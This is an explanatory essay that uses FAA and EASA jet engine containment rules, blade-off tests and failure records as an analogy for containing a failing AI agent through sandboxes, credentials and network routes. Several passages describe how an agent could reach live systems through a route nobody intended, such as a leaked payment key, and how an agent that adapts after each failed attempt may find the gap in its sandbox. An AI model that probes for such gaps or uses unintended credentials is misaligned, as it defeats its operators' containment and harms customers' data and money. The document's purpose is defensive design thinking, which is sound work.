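# Jet engine containment certification as a model for limiting the damage of a failing AI agent

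## What the engine rules require and what an AI agent is

Aviation authorities approve jet engines on the assumption that some parts will one day break. Engine containment certification is the part of that approval that deals with the debris. The engine manufacturer has to show that the casing will hold a broken blade, and that the heavier parts, which the casing is not required to hold, will almost never break. The aircraft manufacturer has to design the aircraft so that it will probably survive if one of those heavier parts breaks anyway.

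An AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, poses a similar problem for its operator. The agent will sometimes do the wrong thing, and the operator has to decide how much damage a mistake can do without being able to list every possible mistake in advance. No regulator applies the engine rules to AI, and whether their structure carries over is an open question. The answer depends on what the rules require, which is less than people often suppose.

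### Blades, discs and casing

A turbofan, the engine on nearly every modern airliner, is a tube with rotating machinery along its axis. A large fan at the front draws in air. Most of that air flows around the engine's core and out the back, providing most of the thrust. The rest enters the core, where a compressor squeezes it and burning fuel heats it. The hot gas spins a turbine on its way out, and the turbine drives the compressor and the fan through shafts.

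The fan, compressor and turbine are built the same way. Each has one or more stages, and a stage is a ring of aerofoil blades, shaped like small wings, around the rim of a metal disc. At full speed every blade pulls outward on the disc, and the disc must supply the inward force that keeps the blades moving in a circle. A fixed shell called the casing surrounds the rotating parts. A part that breaks loose flies off in a straight line, close to the plane in which it was spinning, and usually hits the casing first.

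The damage a fragment can do depends largely on its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. As an invented example, a turbine stage weighs 100 kg and has blades of 0.25 kg each, with their centres of gravity 0.45 m from the axis. If the disc splits into three equal pieces, each piece weighs about 33 kg and has its centre of gravity about 0.25 m from the axis. Speed is proportional to distance from the axis, so a disc piece leaves at a little over half the speed of a blade. It has 133 times the mass and 0.31 times the squared speed, which gives it about 41 times the energy of a single blade. This ratio is the same at any rotation speed, because both parts were turning at the same rate. A casing that could only just stop a blade would therefore not stop a disc piece, and fitting every stage with a casing that could would add a great deal of weight to the aircraft.

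### How the rules divide the work

The US rules treat blades and discs differently because of this difference. The rules come in two kinds of document. A regulation is binding law. An advisory circular describes a way of meeting a regulation that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has found acceptable; an applicant may choose another way but then has to persuade the FAA that it works. *Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards* (1997), the FAA's circular on escaping engine debris (AC 20-128A), states that its guidance is not mandatory and "does not constitute a regulation". The manufacturer is seeking a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design rather than of any single engine.

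Part 33 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR) contains the standards for an engine's type certificate. eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (2023), from the government's online edition of the code, gives the text as of August 2023. The contents list in eCFR's *Airworthiness Standards* (2026) shows the same subparts as of July 2026.

Section 33.19 requires compressor and turbine cases to contain the damage from a failed blade. Section 33.94 requires the manufacturer to demonstrate this on a running engine by making the most critical blade fail at maximum permitted speed. The critical blade is the one whose release most severely tests the casing and unbalances the rotor. The FAA circular *Turbine Engine Rotor Blade Containment/Durability* (1990) traces the containment requirement to the original part 33 and the test section to a 1984 amendment.

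"Contained" has a narrower meaning in that circular than in ordinary speech. A failure is contained if no fragment passes through the engine structure, though some may leave by the air inlet or the exhaust. The engine cannot work with those openings closed, so section 33.19 also requires the manufacturer to define the energy and path of any blade fragments that end up outside the cases. The FAA asks the manufacturer to put the figures for fragments from the inlet or exhaust in the engine's installation manual, where the aircraft's designers can use them.

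Part 33 tries to make disc failure very rare rather than requiring a containment test for discs. Section 33.70 covers life-limited parts, which are rotor and major static parts, including discs, whose failure would probably have a hazardous effect. The operator must withdraw each part after a maximum number of flight cycles, even if it looks sound. To set that limit, the manufacturer needs an engineering plan that shows loads, materials and operating conditions are predictable enough and assesses how the part tolerates flaws from the material, manufacturing and use. A manufacturing plan must ensure that each part has the properties the engineering plan assumed, and a service plan must limit repairs so that the part keeps them.

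Section 33.27 also requires the manufacturer to show, by test or analysis, that each rotor can run for five minutes without bursting at the most severe of several speeds. One is 120 percent of the maximum permitted speed at ordinary power ratings. Another is 105 percent of the highest speed that the worst single component failure would produce. This second speed can be the more severe, because a turbine that suddenly loses the load it was driving speeds up rapidly.

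Section 33.75 requires an analysis of the engine as a whole. The manufacturer works through all the failures it can reasonably expect and sorts their effects by severity. A failure whose only effect is a loss of thrust counts as minor. Seven effects count as hazardous, including the escape of high-energy debris, uncontrolled fire and a complete inability to shut the engine down. The predicted rate of hazardous effects must be no higher than "extremely remote", which the section defines as a range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour. Effects between minor and hazardous may be a hundred times more frequent. This scale follows the principle in the FAA's guidance on the analysis that the likelihood of an event must fall in proportion to the severity of its effects. If the design relies on a safety device or a maintenance check to stop a failure from growing, the analysis must also cover the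 case in which the device or check fails too.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Because estimates for single failures may be too imprecise to add up, section 33.75 lets a manufacturer comply by predicting that no individual failure will cause a hazardous effect more often than once in 10⁸ hours. The eCFR text states that "absolute proof is not possible" at such low probabilities, and it allows engineering judgement and previous experience as support. For certain single elements whose failure rate nobody can sensibly estimate, the manufacturer may omit the number and rely on meeting the requirements for materials, overspeed and life limits. Discs are the obvious candidates. The evidence for the most dangerous part in the engine may therefore consist of careful design, manufacture and scheduled retirement, with no calculated probability. So aviation does not necessarily offer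 a method for producing a trustworthy failure rate for an AI agent.

The last duty falls on the aircraft's designers, who must take precautions under section 25.903(d)(1) of the rules for large aeroplanes to minimise the hazard if an engine rotor fails despite the requirements of part 33. They do not have to contain the rotor. The FAA made this explicit in its *Airworthiness Standards* (1995), which extended the same duty to large helicopters. Manufacturers had read the proposal as a demand for containment shields made of advanced composites and asked the FAA to withdraw it. The FAA answered that it had never specifically required rotor containment in aeroplanes and would not do so in helicopters. A shield could be acceptable, but so could moving a vital component out of the way or installing a second one, and the agency would consider available technology and cost when judging a design.

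People already disagreed about how much such a duty achieves. One commenter on the helicopter rule objected that aeroplane designers had long worked under the same wording and that it had achieved next to nothing. The FAA disagreed, citing service history and engineering studies. It estimated that compliance for a twin-engine helicopter would cost $4,326 and bring a benefit of $5,766, both in present value. It found the case for single-engine helicopters less clear. The twin-engine ratio of 1.3 to 1 is modest, and the benefit depends on the precautions working. The objection also has some force because an instruction to minimise a hazard sets no point at which a designer has done enough. The circular for aeroplanes sets one with numerical goals, such as a chance of catastrophe of no more than 1 in 20 once a third of a disc has broken free.

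The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has parallel engine standards in its specification CS-E and a parallel aircraft rule in CS 25.903(d)(1). The accompanying guidance, *AMC 20-128A Design Considerations for Minimizing Hazards* (2003), is harmonised with the American circular and is also not mandatory.

### The service record

The case for the aircraft rule rests on engine failures in service. The 1997 circular defines an uncontained failure as one in which rotor fragments escape with enough energy to endanger the aircraft. Using reports from the Society of Automotive Engineers, the FAA counted 676 uncontained events on fixed-wing aircraft from 1962 to 1989, during which commercial transports accumulated 1,089.6 million engine operating hours. Of the 676 events, 93 caused significant damage but left the aircraft able to continue flying and land safely. Another 15 caused severe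 damage, meaning a crash landing, critical injuries, deaths or the loss of the aircraft.

Dividing events by hours gives about 0.62 uncontained failures per million engine hours, or one every 1.6 million hours. The two damage classes together make up 108 of the 676 events, or 16 percent. The severe class makes up 2.2 percent, or one event every 73 million hours.

The first of these rates equals 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about six times the upper end of the range that section 33.75 now allows for all hazardous effects combined. The comparison is rough because the current text of the section dates from 2007, long after the engines in the record had entered service, and the 676 events may include fragments with less energy than the section is meant to cover. Severe events were much rarer, at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The totals don't show how much of this difference was due to design and how much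 to luck in the direction the fragments flew.

The record also did not show the problem going away on its own. Severe damage followed 8 of the 512 events up to 1983 and 7 of the 164 events from 1984 to 1989. The rise in the share may be chance because the numbers are small, and the circular does not break down hours by period, so a trend in the rate per hour cannot be calculated from it.

The causes of rotor failures mattered to the FAA as much as their number. They included birds and other foreign objects, corrosion, flaws in the metal, manufacturing defects, botched maintenance and missed inspections. The FAA concluded that many of these causes were "not readily apparent or predictable by failure analysis methods", so its guidelines start the analysis by assuming that a rotor failure will occur. This is probably the easiest reasoning in the engine rules to apply to AI, because it doesn't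 require an explanation of why the part broke.

The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017) gives later figures, covering 2001 to 2012. For high-bypass turbofans, the modern type in which most of the air goes around the core, it lists 58 uncontained blade events, 16 disc events and 19 events involving other parts in 313.5 million flights. That is about 0.3 events per million flights, and roughly one disc event per 20 million. These rates do not show whether the older rate of 0.62 per million engine hours has fallen, because they are per flight, and a flight involves two or more engines running for anything from under an hour to most of a day.

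Discs that escaped the engine caused serious harm more often than blades did. The report grades outcomes by hazard level. A punctured wing tank or severed engine controls can be rated level 3, and a death or the loss of the aircraft level 4. Of the 58 blade events, 2 (3 percent) reached level 3 or above, compared with 6 of the 16 disc events (38 percent). This difference supports the decision to treat the two parts separately.

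A certified casing does not guarantee containment. The same list includes 58 blade events that happened despite the containment rule, though some of them involved fractures of the disc posts that hold the blades, which the report counts in the same category. In one level 3 case, a slab of ice that had built up overnight broke off two fan blades during the take-off run, whereas the standard test releases only one. Fragments escaped through the forward part of the engine and damaged a fuel line that ran along the inlet, and the fuel ignited.

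The Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodologies (CAAM) Committee, an industry working group, has compiled a longer series for discs alone, covering the known uncontained disc events on high-bypass engines from 1969 to 2021. Its *Background* (2023) gives 16 events for 1982 to 1991, 23 for 1992 to 2000 and 13 for 2001 to 2012. The last figure is lower than the 16 in the earlier report, partly because the committee left out discs that escaped along the axis of the engine. The tables in its *Guidance Material for use with CAAM Uncontained Disk Data* (2022) add up to between 85 and 89 events over the whole period, depending on how the committee sorted them. Of these, 33 were at level 3 or above, including 6 at level 4 or above, so nearly four in ten disc failures had serious consequences. This doesn't show that outcomes have worsened since 1962 to 1989, when the figure was 16 percent, because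 the older figure includes blades and other parts.

The committee also found that the worst outcomes were more likely on the ground, where 4 of 30 events reached level 4, compared with 2 of 55 in the air. This is partly because leaking fuel can collect under a stationary aircraft and burn, so the harm a fragment does depends on its surroundings.

### An AI agent and its routes

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program around it treats some of its output as instructions, carries them out and feeds the results back. Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why its software charges some customers twice. The model writes a command to search the code, and the program runs it and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes another command. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the agent reports that it has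 finished.

A tool is a function that the agent can call to act outside itself. This agent's two tools are a shell, which runs any command the agent types, and a function that queries the shop's database of orders. Tools differ enormously in what they let an agent do. A shell is close to a general-purpose tool, because the agent can use it to write and run new programs.

A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder use a system. The database tool uses a password to log in to an account, and that account's permissions limit what a bad query can do. If the account is read-only, the agent cannot delete an order through the tool even if it misreads or ignores its instructions, whereas with write access only the agent's judgement protects the orders.

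The shell runs inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what a program can read, change and contact. In this example, the sandbox holds a copy of the shop's code and can connect to a test server. If the agent runs a command that deletes every file it can reach, it destroys a copy, and the operator discards the sandbox and starts a new one. This is the example's closest parallel to a broken blade that stays inside its casing.

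The database tool's queries, however, leave the sandbox by design, just as air has to leave an engine. If the agent deletes the live order table with a password that permits it, the sandbox has not failed, because it was never meant to block those queries.

The useful unit of analysis is therefore the route, which is one path from the agent to something of value, made of a tool, a credential and a network connection. The database tool, its password and the connection to the live database form a route that the shop intended. There may also be a route that it did not intend. Suppose a developer once left a working key for the payment service in a settings file, and someone copied that file into the sandbox along with the code. The shell can read the file. If the sandbox also allows connections to the payment service, the shell, the key and the connection form a second route, which leads to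 customers' money. A list of the agent's official tools would not show this route. The shop can close it by deleting the key, blocking the connection or taking away the shell, and will normally remove whichever it needs least.

The engine comparison looks useful because both systems have a barrier close to the source of failure, openings in the barrier that the machine needs in order to work, and valuable things beyond it that a designer can move, duplicate or shield. But it seems weaker in two ways. First, a disc fragment has no information, so when the FAA asks designers to consider several fragments at once, it can treat every direction around the shaft as equally likely. An agent reads the error message from one failed attempt and may try something else, so its second attempt is not independent of its first, and it may end up at the gap in the barrier. Second, mass and speed limit a fragment's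 energy, while the harm an agent can do depends on which credentials it can reach, and a careless administrator can increase that access in a minute.

The correspondences in the table are therefore an analogy that needs testing, and no aviation or AI authority has adopted them.

| Engine or aircraft | Proposed counterpart for an AI agent | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Broken blade | A mistake confined to the sandbox, such as wiping a copy of the code | Mistakes have no mass or speed by which to rank them |
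| Disc fragment | A mistake made with a powerful credential, beyond what the sandbox can hold | Credentials change far more easily than discs |
| Casing | Sandbox | A casing meets fragments; a sandbox may meet repeated, varied attempts |
| Air inlet and exhaust | Permitted tools and network connections | An agent can choose which opening to use |
| Fuel tanks, control cables and hydraulic lines | Databases, accounts and payment services at the end of a route | Digital assets may be copied as well as damaged |
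| Position, separation and shielding of aircraft systems | Arrangement of tools, credentials and connections | One credential can link systems that look separate |
| Life limits and overspeed margins | Limits on an agent's use, and tests beyond its normal conditions | Metal fatigue follows known laws; agent errors may not |
| Type certificate | Approval of one combination of model, tools and sandbox | No authority issues one, and the parts change often |

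## How engine casings and Kevlar bands are proved by breaking a blade

Pereira and Revilock point out in *Explicit Finite Element Modeling of Multilayer Composite Fabric for Gas Turbine Engine* (2004), a NASA test report for the FAA, that the fan blade always carries the most kinetic energy of the blades that compress air. The structure around the fan, called the fan containment system, has to stop a blade within a few centimetres and then hold together while the damaged engine shakes and slows to a stop.

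### The energy and the unbalance

Suppose, as an illustration, that a fan blade weighs 5 kg, that its centre of mass lies 0.8 m from the axis, and that the fan turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute. That is 50 turns a second, or an angular speed ω of 314.16 radians per second. With m for the blade's mass and r for the distance of its centre of mass from the axis:

- speed at release: v = ωr = 314.16 × 0.8 ≈ 251 m/s
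- kinetic energy: ½mv² = ½ × 5 × 251.3² ≈ 158 kJ
- unbalanced force on the rotor: mω²r = 5 × 314.16² × 0.8 ≈ 395 kN

The energy is that of a 1.5-tonne car at 52 km/h. While the fan is whole, the pulls of opposite blades on the disc cancel at the shaft. When a blade breaks off, the bearings have to balance the pull of the blade opposite with a force of 395 kN, about the weight of 40 tonnes. The direction of that force turns with the rotor, at first 50 times a second.

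Energy and force both grow with the square of the speed, so a fan turning 10 percent faster would produce 21 percent more of each. A released blade also keeps spinning about its own centre at the rotor's rate of rotation, and the FAA counts that energy too. If the blade in the example were a uniform bar 0.8 m long, the spin would add about 13 kJ, or 8 percent.

### Metal walls and fabric wraps

A hard-wall casing is a section of the engine case stiff and strong enough to stop the blade, and it barely moves on impact. A soft-wall casing has a thin inner ring, then usually a stiffening layer such as honeycomb, then many layers of dry fabric, most often the synthetic fibre Kevlar. Dry fabric has no resin binding its fibres. The blade goes through the inner ring, and the fabric stretches to catch it.

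Stretching helps because the average force needed to stop an object equals its kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance. If the fabric in the example stretched by 12 cm, it would have to exert an average force of about 1.3 million newtons, while a wall that deformed by 2 cm would have to exert 7.9 million. Both figures are too high because real blades crumple and shatter, which uses up some of the energy, but the sixfold difference shows how fabric can compete with metal.

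The rings were solid metal until the 1970s, when manufacturers turned to soft walls to save weight, according to Keith Button's 2018 article on NASA's impact laboratory in *Aerospace America*. The Kevlar in a soft wall needs empty space to stretch into, so the engine's outer shell, the cowling, has to be wider, which adds drag. But the fabric takes the broken blade out of the path of the blades that are still spinning. A hard wall allows a slimmer cowling but leaves the broken blade in the fan's path, where it may hit other blades as the engine slows down. Both designs are in use. The CFM56-7B engine on the Boeing 737-700 has a hard metal wall, and the Honeywell HTF7500 on the Gulfstream G280 business jet has a soft wall of composite and fabric.

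When a fragment hits a metal wall, the wall may stretch around the point of impact, which absorbs much of the fragment's energy. It may also shear, so that the fragment punches out a plug and keeps much of its speed. *Origins of and Damages Caused by Rotor Fragments*, an engine-safety text from Graz University of Technology, collects trial results on this. Shearing is more likely at high speed, partly because many alloys turn brittle when deformed quickly. A rounded projectile gets through a tough wall more easily than a sharp one because it shears a clean hole, while a sharp projectile gets through a brittle wall more easily. Several thin walls stop more than a single wall of the same total thickness, because thin walls bend and stretch where a thick one shears.

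The same trials indicate that the energy needed to pierce a wall grows roughly in proportion to its thickness. A designer can therefore add protection by thickening the wall, but this also adds weight. *Jet Engine Fan Blade Containment Using Two Alternate Geometries* reports that the fan case is already the heaviest single component of a jet engine, and it tests whether changing the shape of the wall could save weight. In the tests, a simulated fan blade was fired at a flat plate and at one that curved outward, away from the blade. The curve forced the blade to bend before its full weight reached the plate, and the curved plate withstood a higher impact speed than the flat one before it failed.

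Composite casings, in which resin binds layers of fibre into a rigid wall, also save weight. Damage in them is harder to predict because the fibres in different layers may run in different directions, and a crack can spread between layers or stop. Button reports that a hard composite wall usually works only with hollow titanium or composite blades, because it can't contain solid titanium ones. For *Impact Testing of Composites for Aircraft Engine Fan Cases*, NASA researchers fired titanium cylinders at flat panels of glass fibre and epoxy, and titanium wedges at half-rings 38 cm across, to learn how such walls break before anyone put one on an engine.

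### What the fabric tests measured

Pereira and Revilock wound strips of fabric 25 cm wide around a steel ring 102 cm across, with a slot in the ring where the projectile would strike. They tilted the ring slightly in front of a gas gun, so that the projectile passed over the near edge and hit the fabric from the inside, as a blade would. The projectile was a flat steel plate of about 320 g. In most shots it travelled at around 275 m/s and carried about 12 kJ. They measured its speed before and after impact with high-speed cameras and calculated the energy the fabric absorbed from the difference in kinetic energy.

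They fired 29 shots, 14 of them at Kevlar and the rest at a light and a heavy weave of Zylon, a newer synthetic fibre. The plate went through in all but three. Five of the shots show the pattern:

| Fabric | Layers | Speed before (m/s) | Speed after (m/s) | Energy absorbed (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevlar | 8 | 273 | 250 | 2.0 |
| Kevlar | 24 | 274 | 151 | 8.3 |
| Heavy Zylon | 8 | 280 | 191 | 6.6 |
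| Heavy Zylon | 12 | 279 | 109 | 10.5 |
| Heavy Zylon | 16 | 277 | 0 | 12.2 |

The heavy Zylon weighs almost the same per layer as the Kevlar, so the comparison is fair on weight. Averaged over the shots, Kevlar absorbed 13.5 kJ for each gram per square centimetre of fabric, and heavy Zylon absorbed 38.9 kJ, nearly three times as much. At those averages, stopping the 12 kJ plate would take about 39 layers of Kevlar, weighing about 7 kg on this ring, or 14 layers of heavy Zylon, weighing about 2.5 kg. *Numerical modeling of engine fan blade-out events*, an undated conference paper from Arizona State University, nevertheless describes Kevlar as the only fabric the FAA had approved for fan containment at the time. One good result in a gas gun does not show whether a material will still work after years of heat and moisture on a wing.

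Two other results matter for the full engine test. The fabric bulged by roughly 8 to 14 cm in the fast shots, so a designer has to leave that much space. Fabric that tore also absorbed less energy than the same fabric could absorb when it held. Pereira and Revilock saw this in the light Zylon. Earlier work on fabrics also found that the absorbed energy drops suddenly once the projectile is just fast enough to get through, so there is little warning that a soft wall is near its limit.

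These shots tested only whether the fabric could catch the plate. The plate carried about a thirteenth of the energy of the example blade, the fabric had no inner ring or honeycomb in front of it, and the test ended when the plate stopped or escaped. The same laboratory also tests what happens to a complete casing after the impact. According to Button, the staff fire a broken blade into the ring at about 300 m/s, then bolt the damaged ring to a frame on the floor. Four hydraulic actuators push and pull on it with up to 11,000 kg of force each, in the pattern of an unbalanced fan slowing down. The actuators take a second to reproduce half a millisecond of the real motion, so the run takes hours. The ring passes if no new crack forms and the impact damage does not spread. A crack all the way round the case could let part of the engine separate.

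A shot costs a few thousand dollars, and the laboratory can fire several in a week. The certification test destroys an engine.

### The blade-off test, step by step

Section 33.94 of the FAA's regulations, *Blade containment and rotor unbalance tests*, requires the engine to contain the damage from a failed blade, without catching fire or coming off its mountings, while it runs for at least 15 seconds after the failure. It requires one test for the most critical compressor or fan blade and another for the most critical turbine blade. The regulation is short, and most of the detail is in the FAA's 1990 circular on blade containment, AC 33-5, which the FAA still lists as active.

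The manufacturer first works out which blade is critical. It compares what each blade could pierce with what the wall around it could stop, and looks for the smallest margin and the greatest unbalance. Some blades have a shroud at the tip, a small platform that meets those of the neighbouring blades and spreads the impact over a larger area of wall. A lighter blade without a shroud may pierce the wall more easily than a heavier one with a shroud, so the FAA wants both analysed.

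In this analysis, the manufacturer assumes the worst case for the casing, with the heaviest blade and thinnest wall that the design allows and the engine at its maximum permitted speed. It also assumes that the blade loses no energy by striking other parts before it hits the casing. If one broken blade would knock out others, the manufacturer includes their mass too. The wall should be at the worst temperature and stress that occur at maximum speed. For most metals the worst temperature is a high one, but some materials, notably carbon composites, grow stronger as they warm up. The manufacturer must therefore look for any realistic combination of conditions that is worse, although the FAA doubts that a lower speed will produce one.

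The test engine must match the approved design in everything that could affect the result, such as case thickness, blade design, rotor supports and the way external components are attached. It must also have a typical aircraft inlet and exhaust, or equivalents that load the case in the same way. The FAA does not require the manufacturer to find or build a test engine with the thinnest permitted wall, so after a pass on a wall of ordinary thickness, the manufacturer must still cover the thinnest one by analysis.

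The engine may run at ordinary sea-level conditions. The test crew releases the blade at maximum permitted speed, when the parts are at their worst operating temperatures and stresses, typically using a small explosive charge in the blade's root. The root is the foot of the blade, which one or more grooves hold in a slot in the disc's rim. The blade must break at the outermost groove, so that the whole aerofoil and part of the root come free, a considerably heavier fragment than the aerofoil alone. If the blade and disc are a single piece of metal with no groove, at least 80 percent of the blade must come off.

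After the blade is released, nobody touches the controls until 15 seconds after a pilot would have had some sign of trouble, such as heavy vibration. This delay represents the time a crew needs to notice and react. At its original speed, the fan in the example would turn 750 times in those 15 seconds, and the unbalanced force would rotate with it, though a real fan slows down. The engine may shut itself down because of the damage at any moment after the release. If it keeps running, the crew must be able to shut it down after the 15 seconds.

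To pass, the engine structure must contain the damage, with no fire inside or outside the engine and no failure of the mountings. The casing may bend and its joints may open, but not in a way that would be hazardous on a typical aircraft.

The FAA sometimes accepts a harsher test in place of the one with a single turbine blade. Some turbines shed all their blades if the shaft breaks, which stops the turbine accelerating before its disc can burst. The casing must then hold all the blades. If the manufacturer has shown that it can, and the same blade is critical in both tests, the single-blade test would add nothing.

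### Slow fragments and open ends

An engine normally fails the test if a fragment gets through the casing, even if the fragment then drops harmlessly to the floor. The FAA's reason is that the engine's containment capability must in that case be "extremely marginal". Ordinary variation between engines could then let a fast fragment through. Suppose the blade in the example comes out at 25 m/s, a tenth of its original speed, so the wall has absorbed 99 percent of its energy. If another engine of the same type had a wall 10 percent thinner that absorbed 10 percent less energy, the blade would come out at 83 m/s. With a torn fabric wall, it could come out even faster, given the sudden drop that Pereira and Revilock describe.

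In the FAA's test, fragments that leave through the inlet or exhaust count as contained. The FAA recommends measuring the path and energy of each piece with high-speed cameras and witness shields, which are panels that record where debris strikes and how hard. The engine manufacturer has to pass these measurements on because it cannot judge the danger alone. The same piece of blade might dent an empty panel on one aircraft and cut a fuel line on another.

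The European rule is now stricter on this point. EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for Engines (CS-E) Amendment 7* (2023) requires the casing to contain any single blade radially, which means that nothing comes out through the side of the engine. Debris that leaves forward or rearward is treated separately. If it could endanger an aircraft, EASA counts it as a hazardous effect, and the manufacturer must show that the danger is extremely remote. EASA encourages the engine and aircraft manufacturers to assess this together, because debris that appears dangerous in an analysis of the engine alone may not endanger a particular aircraft. The engine manuals must record any assumptions used in the assessment about the aircraft's ability to withstand an impact.

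### Composite blades and a gentler break

In the 1990s General Electric applied for approval of the GE90, whose fan blades were made of carbon composite rather than metal. The FAA's *Special Conditions* for the GE90 (1995) allowed the company to break the blade at the line where the aerofoil meets the inner wall of the air passage, instead of at the root, so that only the aerofoil came off. The FAA reasoned that section 33.94 reflected experience with metal blades, and that a composite blade was very unlikely to fail below that line.

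In exchange, the manufacturer had to show that the root and its attachment could withstand twice the greatest centrifugal load they could meet in approved operation, and that their failure at any time in the engine's service life was "extremely improbable". Like a disc, they were also limited to a set number of engine starts and stops.

Several commenters objected to this exchange. Some argued that nobody could establish such a probability for a new material at approval, while hidden defects and variations in manufacture were still coming to light. The FAA conceded that it could not guarantee the figure, but held that the test programme gave equivalent safety. It also conceded that the gentler break might put smaller loads on the engine. Another commenter wanted the company to calculate the effects of a break at the root anyway, so that aircraft designers would have the loads. The FAA declined,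 saying that the conditions already required proof that such a break was not a probable malfunction.

That last refusal is hard to defend on safety grounds. The ordinary test is valuable because it does not depend on an estimate of how often blades break. The special conditions replaced part of the test with such an estimate, and the suggestion would have provided some information in case the estimate was wrong. The FAA's position does have support in the rules for discs, which also rely on strength, careful manufacture and retirement.

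The arrangement has since become more precise. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2015) required the woven composite blades of CFM International's LEAP engine to have a calculated probability of root failure below 10⁻⁹ per engine flight hour. No test before approval could confirm that rate, because one failure would be expected in a billion engine hours, roughly what all commercial transports accumulated between 1962 and 1989. The FAA also required features that stop cracks from growing, several load paths in case one fails, and a plan for monitoring the most heavily used engines in service. FAA's *Special Conditions* (2025) amended these conditions after CFM pointed out an error in the matching ones for another LEAP model.

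EASA's 2023 guidance gives a reason for caution about such numbers. EASA accepts that the controls used for discs make a blade more reliable, but not that they can show that blade failure as a whole is extremely remote, because they do not cover damage from foreign objects. The American conditions are compatible with this position because they concern only the root, which birds and stones seldom hit directly. This holds only if a blow to the aerofoil does not break the root, which the FAA required General Electric to show for an eight-pound bird.

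### When a calculation may replace the test

Section 33.94 requires two engine tests but lets the manufacturer substitute analysis for the one that would produce less rotor unbalance, if it shows that the analysis is equivalent to the test. In practice, manufacturers therefore usually break only a fan blade on a running engine. Pereira, who by 2018 headed NASA's impact laboratory, told Button that the FAA accepts analysis based on earlier test data for blades deeper in the engine, because the walls there are stronger and thicker.

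Manufacturers would like to use analysis in place of the fan test as well. *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy* (Turnberg, 2012), an FAA presentation on a 2009 policy, attributes the pressure for this to better computer models, requests from manufacturers, and a European rule that already permitted evidence other than a test. The policy allows analysis case by case, only with validated methods and only for an engine derived from one that has passed the full test. It suits changes such as a new mounting, a modified containment ring or a new fan section.

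The more a new engine differs from the old one, the more the manufacturer has to do. If the parts are identical and the loads no higher, a comparison may be enough. If the parts and loads are similar, the manufacturer needs a standard stress calculation. If they differ, it needs a detailed simulation that agrees with an engine or component test. If even the simulation cannot predict the outcome with confidence, the manufacturer must break a blade on a test rig. If the loads on the engine mounts are well above those in the original test, that test generally can no longer support the new design.

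The simulations divide the engine into many small pieces, called finite elements, and calculate the forces on each piece in very short time steps. The hard part is specifying how a material behaves as it tears. *LS-DYNA Implemented Multi-Layer Fabric Material Model Development for Engine Fragment Mitigation* (2010) describes a fabric model that took most of its properties from laboratory tests of tension, shear and friction. The researchers then simulated shots that NASA had fired and compared the results. Because most of the properties came from separate experiments, agreement with the shots was evidence for the model.

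The FAA applies similar reasoning to whole engines. The manufacturer must record its predictions before the blade-off test and compare them with the result. A calculation made afterwards does not count as validation, because anyone who knows the result can adjust a model to fit it. Turnberg encourages manufacturers to refine a model after the test, provided the changes rest on physics and are "not tweaks to give better answers". Differences between prediction and test are acceptable if the manufacturer can show they hardly affect compliance.

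Under EASA's guidance, the model should predict the loads on the aircraft from blade release until the fan has slowed to a steady rate. Test engineers check it against high-speed film, strain gauges and accelerometers. Some engines have rotor supports designed to break under extreme unbalance, like a fuse, to reduce the load on the aircraft. A smaller failure might leave the support intact and shake the aircraft harder than a larger one, so EASA asks the manufacturer to analyse the worst blade failure that would not break the support.

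Turnberg lists as difficult to model how fast the engine slows down, how the blade and casing break up, when the fuses break, and containment itself, which matters most. Pereira told Button that even in the simpler case of a metal projectile hitting a flat aluminium panel, a prediction of whether it would pierce the panel would probably be inaccurate. These limits are a good argument for the FAA's insistence on a tested parent engine. EASA is more flexible and accepts a full test, evidence from blade failures on comparable engines, or other evidence that it finds adequate. Where there has been no test, the model must agree with earlier experience.

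### What a single test can show

A blade-off test shows how real parts affect one another during a violent failure. A pipe may crack and spray fuel, a bearing may seize, or a following blade may break in a way that no model included. One pass under severe conditions shows that the design can survive, and engineers can check their model against the recordings.

A single blade-off test cannot show how often the design would survive. The FAA acknowledges that after a blade fails, "secondary events of a random nature" may follow, and that nobody can predict their course precisely. If tests are independent and the casing has the same chance of holding in each, one success shows with 95 percent confidence, the usual statistical standard, only that this chance is at least 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence, by testing alone, that the chance is at least 95 percent would take 59 successes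 without a failure, and each test would wreck an engine.

The calculation is too pessimistic, because it ignores what engineers know about metal and fabric, and because the test conditions are more severe than those in most real failures. But it shows how much of the confidence in a casing comes from the analysis around the test. A test of an AI agent's sandbox would be far cheaper to repeat, but repeating it would help only if the attempts differed from one another.

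One test also covers only one release angle, which determines where the blade strikes the casing and which pipes, joints and brackets are nearby. Turnberg advises manufacturers to examine several release angles to find the worst. EASA also expects them to consider partial blade failures and releases at lower speeds, but admits that predictions are limited, particularly for debris that leaves along the axis. That limit mattered in a later accident involving the CFM56-7B. In the engine's certification tests the blade struck at the top, but in the accident it struck at the bottom and sent debris forward at a wider angle, according to US National Transportation Safety Board findings reported in AVweb's *NTSB: Stronger 737NG Engine Cowls Needed*.

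## Deciding which agent failures to design for

A blade-off test releases one blade from one engine, but the aircraft's designers have to plan for fragments that might escape from any stage of any engine. They first need to agree on what those fragments are. The FAA's 1997 circular gives them a failure model, which lists the fragments with a size, mass, speed and direction for each. The operator of an AI agent needs a similar list but has a much shorter record of failures to build it from.

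### The fragments in the aviation model

The FAA based its list on service experience and tests. The spread angle in the last column extends forward and backward from the stage's plane of rotation. A bladed disc is a disc with all its blades.

| Fragment | Largest size | Mass | Speed | Spread angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third disc | A third of the disc, with a third of the blades' height | 1/3 of the bladed disc | Speed of its own centre of gravity | ±3° |
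| Intermediate | A third of the bladed disc's radius | 1/30 of the bladed disc | Speed of the disc's rim | ±5° |
| Fan blade tip | Outer third of the aerofoil | 1/3 of the aerofoil | Speed of its own centre of gravity | ±15° |
| Small fragments | Outer half of a blade's aerofoil | From the engine manufacturer | From the engine manufacturer | ±15° |

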